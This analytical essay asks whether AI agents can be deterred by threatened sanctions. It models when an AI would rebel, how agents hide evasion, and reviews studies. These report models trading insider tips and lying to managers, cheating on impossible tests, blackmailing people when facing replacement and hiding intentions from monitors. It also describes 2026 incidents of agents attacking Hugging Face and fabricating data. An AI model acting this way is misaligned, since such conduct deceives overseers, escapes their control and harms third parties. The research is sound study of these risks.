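Suppose an AI's lawful future is worth 1,000 to it, a successful rebellion would be worth 5,000, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. It will rebel if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.2. Giving it property that doubles the value of its lawful future raises this threshold to 0.4. But if the property also raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5, an AI that would have obeyed without it will now rebel. So whether owning property makes an AI safer depends on which grows faster, the value of its lawful future or its ability to win.

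Arbel and colleagues expect that many A-corps will profit from trade and legal order, and so will have their own reasons to stop one that goes rogue. They also expect A-corps to develop tools for monitoring their subordinate AIs, and people could then use the same tools to monitor the A-corps. If so, becoming richer might not raise a single A-corp's chance of successfully going rogue by much, since it would face many others with their own resources. But this protection assumes that the others would not join it. If most A-corps ran on copies of the same model and shared a goal, they might all go rogue at once.

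### Making evasion harder

As long as an agent can be sanctioned, a regulator can make evasion more expensive or riskier instead of increasing the sanction. At a sanction of 300, the trading agent makes 30 by spoofing through borrowed accounts. To make it obey, the regulator could raise the sanction above 600, make the accounts cost more than 70 instead of 40, or raise the risk of being sanctioned when using them from 0.1 to just over 0.2. The larger sanction would not deter an agent that can lose only 400, but either of the other changes would.

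The regulator could make evasion more expensive beforehand or punish it afterwards. Tabbach and Nussim compare these approaches in *Controlling Avoidance* and find that regulating avoidance in advance, for instance by taxing it, reduces the incentive for it where such regulation is feasible. An exchange might charge a fee for every trading account, set high enough that a chain of accounts would cost more than spoofing could earn, though honest firms with several accounts would have to pay it too.

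Punishing evasion afterwards is less reliable, because offenders can hide the evasion too. Sanchirico gives the example of the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury and then lied about it at her perjury trial. He accepts that punishing a cover-up helps to deter the original offence, because it makes offending less worthwhile. But it also gives those who still offend a reason to hide the cover-up.

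Suppose the regulator adds a fine for using borrowed accounts, and the agent can pay another 20 to disguise who controls them, which halves its risk to 0.05. The disguise is worth buying if the two fines total more than 400. With both the borrowed accounts and the disguise, spoofing is worth 40 minus 0.05 times the total fine, so the total must exceed 800 to make the agent obey. If the agent could not buy the disguise, a total above 600 would be enough.

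Sanchirico thinks it is often better to design investigations so that hiding achieves less. He recommends exploiting two human weaknesses: people make mistakes when keeping track of a deception, and conspirators often fall out.

AI agents may partly share the first weakness. People write things down because they would otherwise forget them, and these notes become evidence. Prosecutors relied largely on phone logs and worksheets to convict the businesswoman Martha Stewart and her broker of obstructing an investigation into a share sale. An agent that begins every session by reading a file of its own notes is at least as dependent on records. It may lose track of the accounts it has borrowed if it doesn't write them down, but an investigator may find any list it keeps.

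An agent might still manage without the list, or write it in a form only it can understand. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that the law often cannot punish people for failing to create evidence against themselves, and finds that deterring the kinds of avoidance the law can punish does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall. An exchange can partly solve this by keeping its own record of everything an agent does, in a log that the agent cannot alter.

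Lying may be easier for an AI than for a person. Sanchirico argues that a successful liar has to do at least as much work as the investigator, because she must find and remove every contradiction the investigator might notice. A language model could check a long false story for contradictions in minutes. The investigator could use a language model too, so it is hard to say who would benefit more.

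Human conspirators worry that one of them will talk in exchange for a lighter sentence. Copies of an agent that share a goal may not have this second weakness, because they would have no reason to betray one another if their silence served the goal better. Offering a reduced sanction to the first to inform should therefore work better on agents with different goals.

Keeping detection methods secret can also make evasion harder. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the practices people use to detect malicious behaviour, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. An agent has to know the rule and the sanction to be deterred, but it doesn't have to know which patterns of orders the software looks for.

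### Leniency for agents that confess

If an agent confesses, it doesn't have to spend resources on hiding, and the regulator doesn't have to investigate. Sanchirico discusses the economist Robert Innes's proposal to give offenders who report themselves a sanction slightly below the effective sanction they would otherwise face. At a sanction of 300, the trading agent's effective sanction is 70. If the regulator reduces the sanction to 69 for a confession, the agent does better by spoofing openly and confessing than by hiding.

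This eliminates the waste but does not stop the spoofing, since the agent still makes 31. Leniency preserves whatever deterrence already exists, which was too little here. It may still help, because the exchange can reverse the trades sooner and learns how the agent did it, which could make concealment less effective next time.

Innes's proposal is harder to apply when agents differ in how well they can hide. Suppose a second agent would have to spend 75 on the same concealment. Its effective sanction is then 105, so it trades honestly. If the regulator sets the sanction for agents that confess at 69, the second agent will start to spoof and confess. If the regulator sets that sanction at 101, the second agent will stay honest, but the first will keep hiding.

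Sanchirico adds that offenders might confess to a small violation to distract attention from a large one. He suggests this is one reason why companies disclosed disproportionately minor violations under a self-reporting programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The trading agent might likewise admit to one short run of spoof orders, hoping the exchange would not examine the rest.

With an AI, a confession may also reveal a goal its developers want to change. If the trading agent regards retraining as a loss of 50, confessing would bring its total loss to 119, more than it would lose by hiding. The developers could promise not to retrain agents that confess, but they would then have to keep running a system they knew was willing to break the law. They would be likely to break that promise, so it would not persuade the agent.

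### Making lawful conduct pay

The remaining approach is to make obeying more attractive. Nussim and Tabbach find that improving the legal alternatives to crime, for example through subsidies or job training, reduces both crime and avoidance. Better alternatives reduce the net gain from offending whether or not the offender hides, while harsher punishment gives offenders more reason to hide.

At a sanction of 300, concealed spoofing is worth 30 more to the trading agent than honest trading, so the agent would stop spoofing if honest trading earned it another 31. For example, the exchange might pay a small rebate on every genuine order that another trader fills. An agent that used its money for spoof orders would miss the rebates even if nobody caught it, because it always cancels those orders.

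A bonus for a clean record would be much less effective. An agent that spoofed in secret would receive the bonus nine times out of ten, so a bonus of 31 would add only 3.1 to the expected loss from spoofing. The bonus would have to exceed 300 to make the agent obey, just as the sanction would have to rise by more than 300. A reward avoids the problem of concealment only if the agent must actually behave lawfully to earn it.

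In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs with the right to own property and make contracts could gain from trading with people, which would give them more reason to keep the peace. An AI with no rights has little to lose by attacking people who could switch it off at any time, but one with a profitable business would lose its future earnings. A-corps are one way of giving AIs such a business.

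A threat that works costs the exchange little beyond keeping it credible, but to reward honesty, the exchange has to pay the rebate to every honest agent. If it pays 31 each to a thousand agents, only fifty of which would have spoofed without the rebate, it spends 31,000 to influence those fifty. The rebate might still be worth the money if the genuine orders are valuable to other traders.

Paying only the agents that seem likely to offend would be cheaper, but then an agent could profit by seeming dangerous. Rewards also cannot match very large gains. An agent that could steal a million would need a lawful alternative worth almost as much, unless the theft was difficult or the chance of losing everything was high.

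## How present AI agents respond to threatened costs

Those who argue that an agent needs only a goal to be deterred assume that the agent has a stable goal, foresees that a forbidden act may set that goal back, and chooses accordingly. Researchers have tested parts of this on language models, but usually to answer other questions, such as whether the models might be sentient or whether threats raise their test scores.

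To measure how an agent responds to a threatened penalty, researchers have to describe the penalty to the agent before it acts, tie it to a particular act, and check whether the agent does that act less often when the penalty is larger or more likely. If the penalty changes the model's parameters, the experiment measures the effect of training instead. A model may also react to threatening words in a prompt without predicting any loss.

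### Trading points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine language models play a game. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is supposed to get as many as it can. The researchers added a warning that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, either rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version fifty times per model. Without any mention of pain, every model chose 3 every time.

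On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ behaved roughly as a theory of deterrence would predict. They usually chose 3 points when the pain was mild and usually gave up the third point once the pain passed a threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 points by 94%. Other models did not seem to weigh pain against points. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, while Llama 3.1-405b ignored pain on the verbal scale.

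Some models also seemed to misunderstand the verbal scale. Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus usually refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense" but rarely refused when it was "excruciating".

The game measures a response to an anticipated cost, because the prompt states the cost in advance and its size varies. But it isn't quite a test of deterrence, because the user asked the model to score points and choosing 3 is therefore no offence. The pain also doesn't reduce the score, so an agent that pursued only the goal in the prompt would choose 3 however bad the pain was. A model that gives up a point to avoid pain must have some other aim, or a trained habit of avoiding anything described as pain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether threatening an agent's goal would deter it.

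Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, repeated the game with Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and examined the model's internal activity. Gemma almost always avoided 3, however intense the pain was. Its internal activity differed between prompts about pain and prompts about pleasure from the earliest layers on. Adding a signal along this pain-pleasure dimension at a later layer shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3, and a stronger signal shifted it further. Gemma therefore seems to use this information in choosing. However, the two kinds of prompt could also be told apart well by their words. And a model that avoids mild and severe pain equally is not weighing the pain against anything, so doubling the penalty would not change its choice.

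*The Pain Axis* tests three Qwen 2.5 models more directly, by adding a signal associated with pain to their internal activity and comparing how they behave when pressing a button brings real relief and when the relief is fake. The researchers first retrained the models so they wouldn't automatically deny feeling pain, so the results may not hold for the public versions. The experiment tests whether a model tries to end a state it is already in, whereas a threat has to influence the model before the state begins.

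### Shutdown and deletion as costs

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced the pain with penalties more specific to AI: less computing power, the loss of recent abilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion. A sixth version offered free time for choosing 2. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fifty times at each of eleven levels from 0 to 10.

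Only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a large and orderly response to the level of the cost or reward, and 26 showed no trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choice at every level. Claude Opus 4.1 largely ignored every cost except deletion.

Deletion accounted for three of the five orderly responses, perhaps because its scale was the clearest. The scale gave the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that someone would delete the model's weights. We can therefore apply the rule that an agent refrains when p × S exceeds G, where p is that probability, S is the cost the model assigns to deletion, and G is what it gains by not refraining. Choosing 3 instead of 2 gains one point, so a model that follows the rule should give up that point once p × S exceeds 1. The probability at which it switches implies a value for S.

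| Model | Chance of deletion at which it switched | Implied cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | between 0 and 10% | more than 10 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 11% | about 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o | about 39% | about 2.6 points |
| GPT-5 | about 41% | about 2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 45% | about 2.2 points |

The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are only rough, because their choices did not change steadily as the risk rose.

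Taken literally, the last row means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept certain deletion for three extra points in a trivial game. It seems more likely that the model follows a rule of thumb, such as avoiding a bad outcome when its probability is at least 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 may avoid any option that carries a chance of deletion. Changing the gain would help distinguish a rule of thumb from a real trade-off, because an agent that weighs points against the risk of deletion would accept a higher risk for more points. But the third option was always worth exactly one point more than the second, so the experiment did not test this.

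Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown because it would stop them from earning points later, which is the kind of reasoning that deterrence through goals depends on. They added a sentence saying that this was the final round, which should make shutdown harmless to an agent whose only goal is points. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the third point less often rather than more. The threat of losing computing power deterred GPT-4o less, as one would expect, but the threat of human oversight deterred it more.

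The best evidence for this kind of reasoning came from GPT-5, whose response to losing abilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. However, the estimated effect fell only from 0.20 to 0.16, and the researchers ran ten trials per level instead of fifty, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance. The original prompts also never mentioned later rounds, so some models may have assumed from the start that there was only one.

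Other features of the experiment also make its results hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that they could not carry out most of the threats. The study's only gradual response was Gemini 2.5 Pro's to losing abilities, but that prompt defined its scale in terms of shutdown time, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear which loss the model was responding to.

### Insider trading and the risk of detection

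*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, tested GPT-4 in a situation closer to the spoofing agent's. GPT-4 played a stock trader at a simulated company under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway, then hid the real reason from its manager.

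In a brief follow-up, the researchers varied how risky the trade seemed. GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when detection seemed more likely, but it did not always stop. Here GPT-4 was responding to an anticipated sanction, and unlike in the game with points, it had been told that the act was wrong. This result fits Becker's theory best, since a higher chance of being caught (p) reduced offending.

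The follow-up tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A prompt that stresses the risk of detection also reminds the model that insider trading is illegal, so GPT-4 may have been responding to the reminder rather than the risk. Separating the two effects would require keeping the reminder the same and changing only the probability of detection.

It is also unclear whose loss GPT-4 was trying to avoid. Prosecutors would charge the company or its staff, and no one threatened GPT-4 itself. This may not matter much for the argument, because a trading agent whose goal is the company's profit has a reason to avoid a fine on the company.

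### Threats in prompts

Some users believe that threatening a language model improves its performance. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025) by adding threats and offers of payment to difficult science and engineering questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on overall scores, though either could greatly raise or lower performance on individual questions. The experiment measured only the effect of threatening words. A model that does not know the answer cannot avoid the threatened harm by choosing differently, so even an agent that took the threat seriously might have scored no better.

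*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' self-reported motivation and their performance. Mistral 7B rated its motivation before a task at about 86 when the prompt threatened punishment, compared with 81 without the threat. After the task, its rating was slightly lower with the threat than without it, and it performed about 2 per cent worse. A threat to take away money raised the initial rating to 89 and made responses about 4 per cent longer, but did not significantly change performance. Encouragement raised the initial rating to 88, so the model may have been reacting to any sign that the task was important.

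A small informal experiment in 2026 tested whether a threat would deter actual misconduct. It gave the model DeepSeek V4 Pro twenty easy programming problems with contradictory tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. When told to pass "by any means necessary", the model cheated in 83 of 100 attempts. When also told that cheating would lead to it being fed text meant to put it in an unpleasant state, it cheated in 97. It cheated even when its written reasoning described the threatened text as torture.

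Promising pleasant text for not cheating raised the cheating rate even more than the threat did, to 99. Because the two had nearly the same effect, the cause was probably something they share rather than the threat itself. Both mentioned cheating to a model that might otherwise have spent longer looking for an honest solution. A note saying that the tests might be impossible and that the model should not cheat reduced the rate to 67, even though it also mentioned cheating. The prohibition and the permission to fail seem to have helped.

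The experiment threatened the model with unpleasant text if it misbehaved, so the threat had the form of a sanction. But reading the text afterwards would not have made the model pass fewer tests, so an agent that cared only about passing should have ignored the threat. The experiment therefore does not count against the view that one can deter an agent by threatening its goal. A threat to mark any solution that cheats as a failure would have tested that view better. The experiment also used only one model, and its author took the unpleasant text from work on a different model.

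### Penalties that agents learn from

In some experiments, the agents punish each other. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, study groups of reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas, where each agent does better by refusing to cooperate but all do worse if everyone refuses. An agent can give up some of its own reward to reduce another's. In direct punishment, the agent punishes its own partner, and in third-party punishment, it punishes an agent that mistreated another.

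Punishing other agents led to more cooperation. Third-party punishment eventually produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most in the fewest rounds of training. But groups that used direct punishment earned significantly more in total. Punishment reduces the rewards of both sides, so a group that cooperates more is not necessarily better off. Direct punishment also worked better when agents could see one another's reputations and choose their partners.

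These results bear on whether anyone would carry out a threat. Every agent benefits when someone punishes those who refuse to cooperate, but punishing also hurts the punisher, so each agent would rather leave it to others. Reputation can solve this problem if agents that punish fairly attract better partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi also let agents punish cooperators, which many earlier studies did not allow. Punishing cooperators weakens the incentive to behave well, as a regulator's mistaken fines do.

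Punishment in these experiments is a training penalty. After enough training, an agent may cooperate because it has learned to expect a lower reward from refusing, and in that limited sense it anticipates the penalty. But if the penalty changed, the agent would need new rewards to learn this, whereas a trading agent that reads the regulator's rules could respond the same day.

### The incidents of 2026

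Experiments with points and stipulated pain don't show what agents do when their actions affect real people. *Deviant Machines*, by Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University (2026), applies criminological theories to 18 incidents involving AI agents, most of them from training or evaluation. In the largest incident, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and gained access to its production systems. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 evaluation runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In another case, an OpenAI model failed to obtain earnings data, so it made up nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

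Lemieux and Abouzeid do not conclude from these incidents that threats fail to deter AI agents. They point out that classical deterrence requires an offender to anticipate a sanction, and they find no such anticipation in the record. The harm also fell on developers, evaluation partners and victims, not on the agents. The incidents cannot show that deterrence failed, because nobody had tried to deter the agents.

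An agent might still have anticipated a sanction without leaving any sign of it. Much of the evidence is reasoning that models wrote as they worked, which does not always reflect how they reached their decisions. Some agents also concealed what they had done. During training, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. It may have been trying to avoid a penalty, but OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher scores in training, which would explain the concealment even if the model did not expect to be caught.

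When agents did hold back, rules seem to have mattered more than costs. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because they considered it unethical. An internal Anthropic model stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. None of these agents needed the threat of a loss to hold back, and they behaved more like Nerantzi and Sartor's law-abiding machine, which rejects illegal options, than like their self-interested one.

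The incidents offer some evidence for the argument's first two premises. Some agents worked for 10 to 34 hours, and many tried another approach after their first failed, as one would expect of a system that pursues a goal and is not especially short-sighted. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reports that most agents already had the correct answer but believed that the scoring system also required a particular method. If so, they acted to avoid losing points, though they were wrong to expect that loss. Deterrence requires similar behavior, but here the predicted loss led the agents to misbehave.

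The same case shows that it can be hard to know which goal to threaten. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent was looking for reference solutions so it could cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents mostly joined because they were curious about how the scoring worked and hoped to trick it. Under either explanation, a threat to withhold points would target something the agents wanted, but a fine might not.

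Lemieux and Abouzeid's sample cannot show how common such behaviour is. It includes an incident only if an agent misbehaved, somebody noticed, and somebody published an account. It has no comparable cases in which agents behaved well. Only the AI Security Institute reported how many runs it had examined, and its evaluations deliberately left out some of the safeguards in public products. This selection is a particular problem for studying deterrence, because a threat that works leaves no incident to report.

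To deter an agent, a threatened loss also has to depend on what the agent does. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention an earlier study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which 16 models in simulated companies sometimes blackmailed people or leaked information when they faced replacement. The models faced replacement even if they obeyed the rules, so it was not a penalty for blackmail. The study suggests that a threatened loss can motivate a model to resist, but it is not evidence that threatening to replace a model for blackmail would fail to deter it.

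After several of the incidents, developers changed how they scored the models in training. Such changes may correct the misbehaviour, but they can also teach a model to hide it. In an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), which Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning led it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to offenders who respond to policing by offending less visibly, but they do not claim that the cause is the same. They warn that if training penalties are the only way to sanction an AI, Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal could teach evasion. Developers could reduce this risk by not penalising the signals they use for monitoring.

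### Rival explanations

When a language model avoids a threatened penalty, it may only be imitating a character. Language models learn from stories in which people dread pain and computers fight to stay switched on. Keeling and colleagues accept that a model might understand how pain motivates people and use this to imitate them, without being motivated by pain itself. This would not matter for deterrence if the imitation extended to everything the model did. A model that plays a cautious trader and therefore never places a spoof order has been deterred. But a prompt could cast the same model as a reckless trader, and the threat of a fine might then no longer deter it.

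Safety training better explains why some models avoided every level of pain. Developers train models to avoid encouraging harm, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained its refusals in those terms. Such a model has something like a built-in prohibition. It may behave well, but we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it would respond to a larger fine. Keeling and colleagues add that the training might be hiding an ability to weigh pain against points, so these results do not show that the models lack it.

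Sensitivity to wording explains much of the rest. It could explain why some models treated "excruciating" pain as less serious than "extremely intense" pain, and why DeepSeek responded similarly to a threat and a promise. It is a weaker explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior in Keeling's game, because on the numerical scale only the number changed, and the model still responded to it in an orderly way. Even there, a model could learn to be more cautious when the number is larger without comparing the pain with the point it was giving up.

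A model that suspects it is being tested might also ignore a fine that would deter it in real life, because it has no reason to expect anyone to carry out the threat. Or it might behave well because it thinks researchers are watching. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In a different experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. If models change their behaviour depending on who may be watching, they might be responding to a risk of detection, but training could have produced the same habit without the models predicting a penalty.

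The most serious difficulty for the argument is that a model's goal may change with its prompt. In Keeling's game, the goal is to earn points, and in the programming experiment, it is to pass the tests. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the same model could respond strongly to one loss and ignore another, and that a sentence about the final round sometimes changed its responses in ways that earning points could not explain. A threat could still deter an agent with a temporary goal, as long as someone knew the goal. The user who wrote the prompt might know it, but a regulator usually would not.

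A better experiment would give an agent a known goal, such as profit, and a rule it could break for a known gain. With a gain of 100 and a fine of 300, an agent that weighs only expected profit should break the rule when its chance of being fined is 0.2 and obey when it is 0.5. If the gain rises to 200, it should break the rule even at 0.5. It should also ignore an equally frightening penalty that doesn't affect its profits. The researchers would have to vary the wording and collect the fines, so that the agent had reason to believe the threats. A model that was only reacting to the word "fine" would be unlikely to change its behaviour at these points.
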